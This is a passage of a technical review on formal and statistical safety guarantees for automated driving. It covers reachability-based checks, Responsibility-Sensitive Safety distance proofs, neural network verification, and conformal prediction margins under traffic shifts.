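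The check runs during the drive because developers cannot list all traffic situations beforehand. Pek and colleagues estimate that there are about 10⁸² such situations with ten other road users and five lanes, even if each variable takes only 20 values. They place the check in a safety layer between the planner and the controller. Only this layer needs certification, so a company can change the planner, or use machine learning in it, without certifying it again. The prototype modules of the layer have a few thousand lines of code. A redundant memory stores the last verified fail-safe trajectory in case the computer fails, but the car can follow it only if the controller, steering and brakes still work.

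To keep the sets small, the software first assumes that other road users obey certain rules: vehicles do not drive backwards in their lane, they stop accelerating once they reach a set speed, and they change lanes only into one with the same direction of travel. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the software drops the assumption for that road user and computes a larger set.

### Two test scenes and the exact claim

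Pek and colleagues tested the framework on a motorway scene from the CommonRoad benchmark collection and on an urban scene that BMW recorded. On the motorway, the car drives at 23 m/s behind another car, and a third car could cut in from the side. The fail-safe trajectory takes the car onto the hard shoulder and avoids all predicted sets throughout its four seconds. In the urban scene, the car is driving at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h) when a pedestrian about 20 m ahead steps out against a red light. The car follows its fail-safe trajectory and avoids her.

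A full cycle took 16 milliseconds on the motorway and 14 milliseconds in town, on a 1.4 GHz processor. Of the 16 milliseconds, predicting the sets of three cars took 11 and the final intersection check took one. These times would fit within the 50 milliseconds available to a planner running at 20 Hz, but only because the scenes are sparse. If prediction time grows in proportion to the number of cars, predicting thirty cars would take 110 milliseconds, unless the software predicts them in parallel. Pek concedes in a later paper that existing online verification is too slow for replanning at 20 Hz and above. He adds that these methods cannot guarantee safety over an unlimited time and that many offer no alternative when a plan fails.

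The two scenes illustrate the method but cannot show how often a car would have to abandon its plan in ordinary traffic. Pek and colleagues left tests on a real vehicle for later, though Althoff and Dolan had already driven an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University using an earlier form of the check, described in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (2014).

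In these tests, Pek and colleagues limit pedestrian acceleration to 0.6 m/s², which looks too low. A person starting from rest could then cover only 2.7 m in 3 seconds, less than half the 6 m that the limit on pedestrian speed alone allows. The smaller set of predicted positions makes driving easier, but a pedestrian can leave it just by setting off briskly. Someone who reaches a walking speed of 1.4 m/s within a second accelerates at more than twice the permitted rate.

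The paper concludes that its fail-safe plans are free of collisions for any feasible behaviour of others. This is too broad, because the sets initially leave out unlawful behaviour. Suppose an oncoming car crosses the centre line. The software verified its stored fail-safe trajectory on the assumption that the car would stay on its side. Once the car crosses, the software computes a larger set, but there may no longer be a manoeuvre that avoids that set.

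The method supports the claim that the vehicle does not cause a collision as long as other road users act lawfully and stay within the assumed limits. Pek calls this "legal safety" in his dissertation, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020). Althoff and Dolan are more careful and claim safety only with respect to "the modeled uncertainties and behaviors".

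Some verified systems barely model how other vehicles behave. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compute reachable sets for a one-tenth-scale racing car. When the car's set overlaps an obstacle or another car's set, the software switches to a simple safety controller. The researchers allow for uncertainty in their own car's motion but assume that an opposing car keeps its speed and direction over the short horizon, so the proof doesn't cover an opponent that brakes or swerves.

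### A following distance with a proof

When one car follows another in a single lane, the worst case has a formula. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived it for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules from the company Mobileye. They assume that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates throughout its reaction time and only then starts to brake. The minimum safe distance between the two bumpers is

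d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f) }.

- v_r and v_f are the present speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time.
- b_r is the deceleration that the rear car is certain to achieve after the response time.
- b_f is the hardest braking assumed of the front car.

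Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s before it responds. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

The proof needs to consider only the start and the moment when both cars have stopped, because the gap is smallest at one of the two. The front car brakes harder than the rear car, so if they ever have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap only shrinks. The formula prevents a collision at both moments.

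If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. For the time ρ it may accelerate by no more than a, and then it must brake at b_r or more until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction over successive dangerous episodes that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front. When several cars are nearby, the responding car computes the permitted acceleration for each and obeys the strictest limit.

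Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that this condition guarantees future safety even though it refers only to present positions and speeds. This helps with one weakness of reachable sets. A four-second fail-safe trajectory is of limited use if the car is in danger in the fifth second, but if the trajectory ends at a safe following distance, the car can continue from there with the proper response.

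The result depends heavily on the assumed values. In each row of the following table, one value differs from those in the example.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |
| Rear car achieves only 3 m/s² | 76.7 m |
| Rear car responds within 0.3 s | 34.1 m |

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the proof no longer applies, and whether the cars collide depends on how much better the rear car performs than its assumed worst case. The proved distance of 56.5 m is 5 m too short for that worst case, in which the rear car accelerates for the full second, brakes at only 4 m/s² and hits the stationary front car at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). If the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after the same delay, it stops 25 m short of the front car.

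RSS also has rules for oncoming traffic, cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. It is meant to guarantee that the vehicle never causes a collision. The vehicle could still be in one, because a car with others on all sides can do nothing if they close in on it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules and kept to the assumed limits. Hasuo notes that the claim of responsible behaviour is not a theorem in the strict sense, because RSS states its principles of responsibility only informally.

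### From the formula to the code

A proof on paper can contain mistakes, and software can differ from the formula it is supposed to implement. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) addresses both problems with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems in which a computer controls physical motion.

Their model repeats two steps. In the control step, the cars may choose any acceleration within their limits if the distance is safe. Otherwise, the rear car must make the proper response. In the motion step, the positions and speeds change according to the chosen accelerations. Strauss and Mitsch prove that no sequence of these steps, however long, leads to a collision. To do so, they show that after every repetition, the rear car would stop behind the front car if both braked immediately, the rear car at b_r and the front car at b_f. They also prove the corresponding result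 for two cars driving towards each other, where both have to brake.

A further theorem shows that if the cars start any closer together than the formula requires, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. A developer who wants shorter gaps therefore has to justify different limits rather than refine the calculation.

The model permits many behaviours, but a real controller needs to pick one. Strauss and Mitsch extend the proof to a concrete controller by refinement, which means proving that the model permits everything the controller can do. For example, the proof covers a controller that always accelerates as hard as allowed while the distance is safe, even if the ride is uncomfortable. They then translate the controller into Python and prove that the Python program can reach only states that the original could reach.

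This last proof assumes exact arithmetic. Real programs round numbers, and at the edge of the safe distance a rounding error could cause the wrong decision. Strauss and Mitsch suggest addressing this with interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower bound for every number. The proof also covers only motion along the lane. They left sideways movement for future work because a car can reverse its sideways motion without stopping first, so the argument doesn't transfer directly.

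KeYmaera X can also generate a monitor that compares what happens during a drive with what the model permits. In a simulated test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have begun to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that point, when the proper response could still have prevented the crash that followed.

An alarm about another driver is less useful. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the model's limit is 8, the monitor can detect this only after the braking has begun. By then, the rear car is already following at a distance based on the limit of 8.

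### Perception and the vehicle model

All these proofs start from the software's estimate of the current scene. A bounded measurement error is easy to include, as with the extra 0.2 m around the pedestrian. Speed errors also need an allowance. If the front car drives at 19 m/s and the sensors report 20, the required distance in the example rises by 2.4 m. A pedestrian whom the perception module fails to detect has no reachable set, so the check doesn't account for her. For areas that the sensors cannot see, a planner can assume there is a hidden road user at the edge of the visible area and avoid that person's reachable set too, but this doesn't help with a person in plain view whom the network fails to detect.

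Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and statistically. They aim for a probability of a fatality of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour of driving, and propose to support it with about 10⁵ hours of recorded data and several independent sensing systems. A vehicle with a perfect proof for its planner would therefore still have only a probabilistic guarantee overall, which would depend on how independent the sensing systems' errors are.

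The model of the vehicle can also be wrong. In the table, if the car brakes 1 m/s² less hard than assumed, the required distance grows by 20 m, four times as much as for an error of 2 m/s² in the front car's braking. The manufacturer can measure the brakes, and 4 m/s² leaves a wide margin on a dry road, but no car can brake that hard on ice. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet roads, ice and snow, but the vehicle then has to recognise the surface before it needs to brake. Strauss and Mitsch leave tyre friction out of their model because it would make the proof considerably harder.

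### Do worst-case sets stop the car?

Suppose the pedestrian at the crossing stands 2 m from the car's path, which is common on a narrow pavement. The car can hold 10 m/s until it is 10 m away. At that point, no plan that continues for another half-second passes the check, and the car has to brake at 8 m/s² for someone who may not intend to cross. A better planner would slow down earlier. One way to get past her is to drive at 2 m/s, because from that speed the car can stop before she reaches it. With the calibrated margin of 1.7 m, the car would pass her without slowing down.

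At one crossing this delays the vehicle by a few seconds. Along a busy pavement, a vehicle that treats everyone this way would drive at walking pace. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Fang Da, 2022) describes a similar problem on a two-lane road. A slow car in the right lane might move left, so after a few seconds its reachable set fills both lanes. An automated car in the left lane finds no trajectory that avoids the set, so it has to stay behind a car in a different lane. A human driver overtakes, knowing that the slow car can block only one lane at a time.

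Traffic rules only partly solve the problem. In Da's example the lane change is lawful, so no rule excludes it from the set. Da also thinks the rules researchers have formalised so far are too simple for real traffic, since most of them concern driving direction and safe distances.

Da's solution is to verify a strategy, which contains a separate trajectory for each possible future. Each trajectory only has to avoid collisions in its own future. Because the car cannot react to something before it happens, two futures that are identical up to some moment must have identical trajectories up to that moment plus the sensing delay. During the drive, the car follows the trajectory for any future that fits what it has observed so far. All the futures that still fit share the same trajectory up to the present, and the real future is among them, so the car is always on the trajectory that avoids collisions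 in the real future.

Da compared a planner of this kind, the strategy planner, with one that must find a single trajectory that avoids all the reachable sets. Each was tested in 100 variations of each of four simulated scenes. In the overtaking scene, the single-trajectory planner never got past, while the strategy planner overtook every time without a collision. The single-trajectory planner averaged 5.0 m/s and the strategy planner 9.9 m/s, against a target of 10 m/s. At a crossing without signals, the strategy planner went ahead of the other car in 36% of runs, compared with 12% for the single-trajectory planner. When an oncoming car might turn across its path, the strategy planner went first in 57% of runs, compared with 34%. Neither planner had a collision in the two intersection scenes.

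The fourth scene was a merge into a dense row of cars. The strategy planner merged before the fourth car had passed in 88% of runs, compared with 30% for the single-trajectory planner. It still collided in 5% of runs, compared with 16% for the single-trajectory planner. Da attributes the collisions to the scripted cars, which sometimes trapped the vehicle when one braked and the car behind it did not. If so, dense traffic can leave a planner without any safe strategy, and the theorem gives no guarantee in that case. Da ran the tests in a company's own simulator, with simple predicted sets.

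The comparison is also a little unfair to existing methods. Da's baseline must avoid all the reachable sets over the entire planning horizon, whereas Pek and colleagues require this only for the next short section and the fail-safe trajectory. A car that checks its fail-safe trajectory in every cycle already benefits from new observations, as at the crossing, so Pek and colleagues' method might well complete the same overtaking manoeuvre.

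Another advantage of a stored fail-safe trajectory is that it remains safe if the car loses its sensors immediately after the check. A strategy, as Da acknowledges, needs working sensors throughout. A vehicle could use a strategy for ordinary driving and keep a fail-safe trajectory for sensor failures, although one may not always exist in dense traffic.

Recent work also tries to make the sets smaller or faster to compute. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) considers vehicles whose dynamics the observer knows only approximately. For instance, their steering may respond up to 18% more or less than expected. On Das and Ornik's computer, a standard tool took 0.457 seconds to enclose the motions of all the vehicles that fit this description. Their method instead chooses the one vehicle model that can advance almost the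 furthest towards the observer and computes the reachable set for that model alone, which took 0.154 seconds. Their simulated vehicle replans every 0.4 seconds, so it can predict two neighbours in time with the fast method but none with the standard tool.

Das and Ornik's faster method gives up the proof because, as they state, the fast set does not enclose all possible motions. In the directions they report, it extends up to 4.8% less far towards the observer than the full set, and it can be much smaller sideways. Their planner adds a margin of 0.28 m, which is more than the largest reported shortfall towards the observer (about 9 cm), but they do not show that it covers the missing area at the sides. A neighbour could therefore swerve within its physical limits and still leave the set. This may be a reasonable compromise for a planner, but it removes the reason to use reachable sets as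 a safety check, which is that they contain every possible motion.

### Who decides what is foreseeable?

Smaller limits give smaller sets and smoother driving, but they also make it more likely that somebody will exceed the limits. The right balance cannot be derived mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss this trade-off for the front car's braking. If the model assumes that the front car could stop instantly, the vehicle has to stay 81.5 m behind it at 20 m/s, and traffic cannot flow normally. If the assumed braking is gentle, the proof will often not apply. They argue that regulators should set the values, because these determine what every driver, human or robotic, may expect of others.

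RSS takes its standard from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. A driver prepares for a sudden stop by the car in front, but not for every physically possible event. Hasuo's example of an event that a model may leave out is a comet that hits the front car and stops it suddenly. Most hard cases are more ordinary, such as a child running into the road, or hard braking by a modern car on a dry road, which can exceed 8 m/s².

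Hasuo mentions IEEE 2846, published in 2022, as a notable effort to bring RSS into an international standard. The standard sets out which assumptions about reasonably foreseeable behaviour a safety model has to make, such as how hard a car in front may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move, but it does not prescribe their values. Two manufacturers could therefore both meet the requirement for the front car by assuming braking limits of 8 and 10 m/s². In the example, their vehicles would keep distances of 56.5 m and 61.5 m, each with a valid proof. Someone comparing the two needs the proofs, the assumed braking limits and evidence of how often real traffic exceeds those limits.

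## Can the neural network itself be formally verified?

If a safety layer checks every plan, the network behind the plan does not need to be formally verified. Verification matters more when a vehicle has no safety layer or when a network steers it directly. Existing tools can already prove simple properties of fairly large networks. For a trajectory predictor, the harder task is finding a property that a tool can prove and that also makes the car safer.

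### Bounding the output of a network

A trained network is a fixed function f. A verifier receives a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and tries to prove that

f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X.

If some input in X produces an output outside Y, the verifier should return that input as a counterexample. For the predictor at the crossing, X could contain every history of positions within 0.2 m of the measured one, and Y every forecast within 0.5 m of the original forecast. Researchers call this kind of property local robustness. Testing cannot prove it, because X contains infinitely many histories.

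Most verification methods were developed for networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A very small network with two of them is

y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x), for x between 1 and 2.

The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. Here 2x − 1 lies between 1 and 3, and x between 1 and 2. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged, and the method bounds their difference, y, between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 1 = 2. But y equals (2x − 1) − x = x − 1, which lies between 0 and 1. The interval [−1, 2] is three times too wide because it combines the largest value of one ReLU, which requires x = 2, with the smallest value of the other, which requires x = 1. Like over-approximated reachable sets, such bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so a property that they fail to prove may still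 be true.

Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. The half from 1 to 1.5 gives [−0.5, 1] and the half from 1.5 to 2 gives [0, 1.5], so together they give [−0.5, 1.5]. Sixteen equal pieces give about [−0.06, 1.06]. This works well for one input, but cutting each of ten inputs into sixteen pieces produces about a trillion boxes.

Linear bound propagation instead tracks how each unit depends on x. In the example, it subtracts x from 2x − 1 to get x − 1, which gives the exact range [0, 1] without splitting.

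This method loses precision when the input of a ReLU can have either sign. If x ranges from 0 to 2, then 2x − 1 ranges from −1 to 3. The verifier now encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, 1.5x from above and α(2x − 1) from below, where it may choose any slope α between 0 and 1. Subtracting x gives

α(2x − 1) − x ≤ y ≤ 0.5x.

The upper bound is at most 1. The lower bound falls to −1 with α = 1, but with α = 0.5 it is −0.5 everywhere, which is exact because the true range is [−0.5, 1]. Some tools search for good slopes automatically. In a deep network the bounds usually stay somewhat loose, because the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer.

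Complete methods remove the looseness by treating the two sides of a ReLU as separate cases. For x up to 0.5, the ReLU of 2x − 1 is zero and y = −x, which gives [−0.5, 0]. For larger x, y = x − 1, which stays within [−0.5, 1]. Neither case involves an approximation, so with enough time a complete method either proves the property or finds a counterexample. However, n undecided ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for n = 300. Practical tools use branch and bound, which computes linear bounds first, splits only where the bounds are too loose, and drops a case as soon as its bounds prove the property.

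### How large can the network be?

The yearly verification competition gives the best comparison of current tools, because its organisers run them all on cloud computers of equal cost. It had 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it grew to 11 teams and 24 main benchmarks the next year, and that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 1,982 of the solved problems and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The program combines linear bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound.

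The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, shows how much faster verification tools have become. Its 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But parameter count is a poor measure of verification difficulty because the size of the input set matters as much, and some of the VGGNet16 properties let only a single pixel vary. The two networks in the vision transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow because attention, the mechanism by which transformers weigh parts of their input against one another, is hard to bound. Many current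 trajectory predictors also use attention.

A developer can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. One of the competition's benchmarks contains six such image classifiers. Its designer deliberately included many hard problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60. One of the classifiers, trained to withstand brightness changes of up to 8/255 (about 3%) in every pixel, labels only 57.2% of ordinary test images correctly. The verifier could prove that the label stays correct under such changes, which are far smaller than those caused by nightfall, for 35.5% of the images.

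Verification tools can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They counted none from Vibecheck, which came second and which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool. Many verifiers also ignore rounding errors. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Such proofs would help a safety case more than the ability to verify larger networks.

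### A stable forecast can still be wrong

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves predicting how road users will move. The closest is a set of three Collins Aerospace networks that predict the remaining life of an aircraft component from recent sensor readings. These networks have up to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, and seven tools solved all 62 problems. A pedestrian predictor that reads eight past positions has only 16 inputs, so local robustness should be provable if its network is small.

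However, the proof would be little evidence that the forecast is right. For example, the predictor that always forecasts waiting returns the pedestrian's last measured position. Changing that measurement by 0.2 m changes the forecast by 0.2 m, so the predictor passes the robustness test above for every possible history. Its forecast is still wrong by 4.2 m when the pedestrian steps out.

Robustness can conflict with accuracy. A 20 cm forward shift may be the first sign that a pedestrian at the kerb is about to cross, and a good predictor should respond by changing its forecast by several metres. Training the predictor to ignore small movements could make robustness easier to prove but also make the forecasts less accurate.

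A more useful property would be that the forecast is always within 1 m of where the pedestrian will be. To state it formally, the developer would need a formula for the pedestrian's future position, and there is none. Recordings contain the true positions for a finite number of histories, but checking the network against those is testing, not formal verification. A verifier can only compare a network with a written requirement, and nobody can write down the most important one. This is the specification gap, and faster tools do not close it. *Science of Safe AI* notes that semantic properties in general usually have no analytical form.

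Developers can still specify some useful properties. For example, if a pedestrian's top speed is 2 m/s, their forecast position should never move more than 1 m in half a second. A verifier could prove that the predictor respects this limit, although it is simpler to add a few lines of code that shorten any longer step. The limit excludes absurd forecasts but does not help choose between the two plausible ones, waiting and stepping out, because both satisfy it.

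Other requirements compare two forecasts. For example, if two pedestrians differ only in how fast they approach the road, the predictor should not forecast a later arrival for the faster one. A violation would probably reveal a defect that does not show up in the average error. But such a rule must be written carefully, because someone who runs towards a kerb may be more likely to stop there than someone who strolls. In 2026, the competition introduced a specification format that can express properties involving several runs of the same network.

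The set of inputs is also hard to specify for camera images. Verifiers often let every pixel vary by a small amount, but rain and fog change many pixels by large, coordinated amounts. One competition benchmark defines the images with a second network, which generates a picture of a vehicle ahead from a chosen distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier then checks whether a network that estimates distance recovers roughly the chosen value. The two best tools proved this for 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Such a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, which may not include snow if it was trained on sunny streets.

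### A proof about steering in fog and darkness

Steering has a clearer requirement than forecasting, since the car has to stay in its lane. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to prove a related property for end-to-end networks that turn camera images into steering commands. They used two roads in the CARLA simulator, a motorway-like loop and an urban arterial with tighter bends. For each road, they trained one network on clear images and another on a mix of clear, foggy, night and low-sun images. Each network has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLUs. The networks only steer, while a conventional controller holds the speed at 8.9 m/s (20 mph).

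To describe a disturbance, the researchers rendered the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog. They then blended the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The verifier therefore handles one unknown number, s, instead of thousands of pixels. It cuts the range of s into 16 pieces, computes linear bounds for each, and keeps the worst. Using more pieces helped more than using a more elaborate bounding method.

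The property concerns the change in steering that the disturbance causes. The car has 0.668 m of room on each side of its lane. With speed v, wheelbase L and a constant steering error Δ, it drifts sideways by about

v² T² Δ / (2L)

in T seconds. Ghalan and colleagues chose T = 1.85 s to match the steering errors at which simulated cars on the motorway began to leave their lane. This gives a tolerance of about 0.84° of steering. The network passes if the steering change, averaged over sampled positions along the whole lap, stays within this tolerance in both directions, even if s takes a different value at every position.

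The study has 16 combinations of road, network and condition. Four are clear-weather cases with zero disturbance, so there is nothing to prove. The verifier proved five of the other 12. The table also shows how the same networks drove in the fully rendered condition.

| Road and training images | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, clear only | Proved | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
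| Motorway, all conditions | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| Arterial, clear only | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane | Not proved, left lane |
| Arterial, all conditions | Not proved, stayed in lane | Not proved, stayed in lane | Proved |

The car stayed in its lane in all five proved cases, though in low sun on the arterial its largest deviation was 2.19 ft, which used all the available room. The car also drove well in two cases that had no proof. Loose bounds do not explain the missing proofs, because in both cases the researchers found specific sequences of disturbance strengths that push the average about 20% beyond the tolerance. These sequences vary the strength from one position to the next, which no simulated drive did.

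Averaging makes the property much weaker than a guarantee that the car stays in its lane. On the arterial, the average covers 133 positions, about 14 m apart. If the steering changes by ten times the tolerance at one position and not at all at the others, the average change is less than 8% of the tolerance and the network passes. The car would leave its lane if that error lasted 1.85 seconds. Errors to the left in one bend also cancel errors to the right in another. Ghalan and colleagues first tried judging networks by their worst single image, but this rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds would have been a better compromise.

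Their own results suggest this weakness. On the arterial, the network trained only on clear images had an average steering change of 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun. Both values are acceptable, yet the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. The researchers attribute the failures to intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, at which the average does exceed the tolerance. But the car drove in the full conditions, so the intermediate strengths cannot explain the failures, which the average did not detect.

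The blended images may also misrepresent thin fog. Distant objects still disappear in thin fog, but they keep at least half their contrast in an even blend of a clear and a foggy image. The researchers had rejected a physical formula for fog because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's fog, although the images looked similar. The same could be true of the blends, and the researchers leave driving tests at intermediate strengths to future work. They also had to leave out rain because the simulator renders it with random variation.

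For this property, 1,330 separate images, one for each of ten strengths at each of 133 positions, would be enough to find the worst combination, because the largest possible average is the average of the largest values at each position. The paper emphasises that there are 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive, but they don't all need to be tested. The proof adds coverage of the strengths between the ten samples. This is useful and took only a few minutes on one graphics processor, but it is a much smaller gain than covering 10¹³³ combinations that could not otherwise be checked.

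The proof also applies only to images from the recorded positions. If a steering error moves the car sideways, the camera produces images that the verifier has not checked. The study includes no pedestrians or other traffic and excludes the intersections on the arterial. Verification is a promising way to find weaknesses before a test drive, but this kind of proof does not establish that the car will stay in its lane or avoid a collision.

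### Proving a bound from estimated error rates

When a network is too large to verify formally or its task is too hard to specify, a developer can measure how often it errs and prove how those errors affect the rest of the system. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) do this for systems that estimate their own state, such as position, from camera images. They treat the vision network as a black box and assume that the controller and the vehicle's motion are known exactly.

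Their method has three steps. They first run the system many times, record how the estimated state differs from the true one, and compute a confidence interval for the probability of each kind of error. These intervals define an interval Markov decision process, a model that represents every system whose error probabilities lie within them. A program called a probabilistic model checker then computes the highest probability of failure among these systems. Finally, they collect data in the environment where the system will operate and calculate how likely the error probabilities there are to lie within the same intervals.

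Suppose a car overestimates its distance to the crossing by more than 2 m in 20 of 1,000 independent recordings. A 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. Suppose also that the car stops too late only if this error occurs in two successive planning cycles. If errors in different cycles are independent, the highest probability of stopping too late within this interval is 0.031 × 0.031, or about 0.1%.

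The calculation from 3.1% to 0.1% is a proof, but it starts from an estimate and assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful in traffic. Peper and colleagues similarly model the environment's random influence as a new draw at each time step, whereas glare from a low sun can last for several seconds. If every error persisted into the next cycle, the failure probability could be as high as 3.1%, about thirty times the proved bound. A developer could reduce this problem by including the previous error in the model's state, but the larger model would need more data.

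The check against the new environment is also an estimate that depends on a prior belief about the error rates. If the car made the same error in 10 of 200 recordings from a new town, and every error rate was considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that the town's true rate lies between 1.2% and 3.1% would be about 5%. The bound of 0.1% would then be almost useless there. The check can also raise a false alarm, because the error rate may fall below the interval in a town where the camera works unusually well, even though the car is safer there.

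Peper and colleagues report that their check reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones in two case studies. The first was a synthetic waypoint-following task, and the second was Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car gains momentum between two hills. In Mountain Car, the network estimated only the car's position, and the controller received the true velocity. Neither case study included other road users. Their intentions are harder to estimate than a position, and the developer learns their true next move only after they make it.

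## What happens to the guarantees when traffic changes?

Traffic can change because of rain, a market that crowds the pavements, the operator's expansion to a second city, or a new kind of vehicle. A calibrated margin depends on how often people behave in each way, so it can fail when rare behaviour becomes common. A worst-case proof covers all behaviour within its assumed limits, however often each kind occurs, but it no longer applies once somebody exceeds those limits.

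Coverage can fall even if no individual behaves differently. Suppose the developer calibrated the 1.2 m margin on recordings with three pedestrians each, and all three stay within 1.2 m of their forecasts in 95% of encounters. On market days, ten people stand at the crossing. If their forecast errors are independent and each person is as predictable as before, all ten stay within 1.2 m in only 84% of encounters. Calibrating in a simulator can also lower coverage. Lindemann and colleagues list the gap between simulation and reality as one reason new cases may not follow the calibration distribution.

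### How much coverage can a shift cost?

The simplest bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let ε be this distance between the scores in the recordings and the scores on the road. One such event is that the new score is no larger than C, so its probability cannot fall by more than ε:

P( R₀ ≤ C ) ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

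With ε = 0.03 at the crossing, the guarantee drops from 95% to 92%. The developer can restore 95% by calibrating at δ = 0.02. Then k is 980, and the margin is the 20th-largest of the 999 errors instead of the 50th-largest.

The largest errors determine how much this correction widens the margin. If 40 of the 999 recorded pedestrians stepped out, the predictor that always forecasts waiting has a 50th-largest error close to zero, but its 20th-largest is 4.2 m. If three more pedestrians in a hundred step out in a new town, coverage with the old margin falls from 96% to 93%. The correction prevents this drop, but the car has to slow for everyone at the kerb.

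The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that the whole shift is harmful. It also concerns shifts in forecast errors rather than in how people move. If people in another city walk faster but are no harder to forecast, the old margin works as well as before.

This correction is impossible once ε reaches δ, because the developer would have to calibrate at δ = 0, which requires an infinite region. A planner with a failure probability of one in a million could tolerate only a shift smaller than one in a million, which is too small to measure.

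The most direct way to restore the original guarantee is to record new encounters. The true position is known three seconds after the forecast, so a car produces calibration data as it drives, and 999 new recordings are enough if traffic then stays the same. But the car also needs a margin during those 999 encounters, and a storm may end before the car has met 50 people.

### Reweighting the recordings

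If a new city differs only in its mix of conditions, the developer can give more weight to recordings made in conditions that are more common there. Suppose it rained in 10% of the recorded encounters but rains in 50% of encounters in the new city. If the error exceeds 1.2 m in 3% of dry encounters and 23% of wet ones, it exceeds 1.2 m in 5% of the recorded encounters and 13% of encounters in the new city.

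The developer gives each wet recording a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each dry one a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Each weight is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the conditions in the new traffic divided by their probability in the old. The developer then sorts the recordings from smallest error to largest and sets the margin to the error at which their cumulative weight reaches 95% of the total. The total includes the weight of the new encounter, whose error is treated as infinite. This method uses far more knowledge than the total variation bound, which uses only the distance between the two mixes of weather. That distance is 0.4, so the bound guarantees a coverage of only 55%.

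Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, give two requirements for reweighting. The developer must know the likelihood ratio or estimate it very accurately, and the distribution of outcomes for any given input must stay the same. Estimating the ratio for everything the predictor receives, such as all recent positions of all road users, is much harder than counting rainy days. The second requirement means that pedestrians in the new city must behave in the rain as the recorded ones did. If they run for shelter where the recorded ones carried umbrellas, the margin will be wrong even with the right weights.

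Weighting also cannot make up for scarce or missing data. The 100 or so wet recordings now carry half the total weight, which makes the margin roughly as reliable as one from 360 equally weighted recordings. Weighting cannot represent a snowy city at all if none of the recordings show snow.

### Allowing for a bounded shift

Robust conformal prediction requires a limit on the size of the shift and uses a margin large enough for every distribution within that limit. Moving from the 950th score to the 980th is the simplest case. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) also describes a version in which every error may grow by up to a fixed amount and a fraction of encounters may change arbitrarily. If errors may grow by up to 0.2 m and 3% of encounters may change arbitrarily, the margin at the crossing is the 981st score plus 0.2 m.

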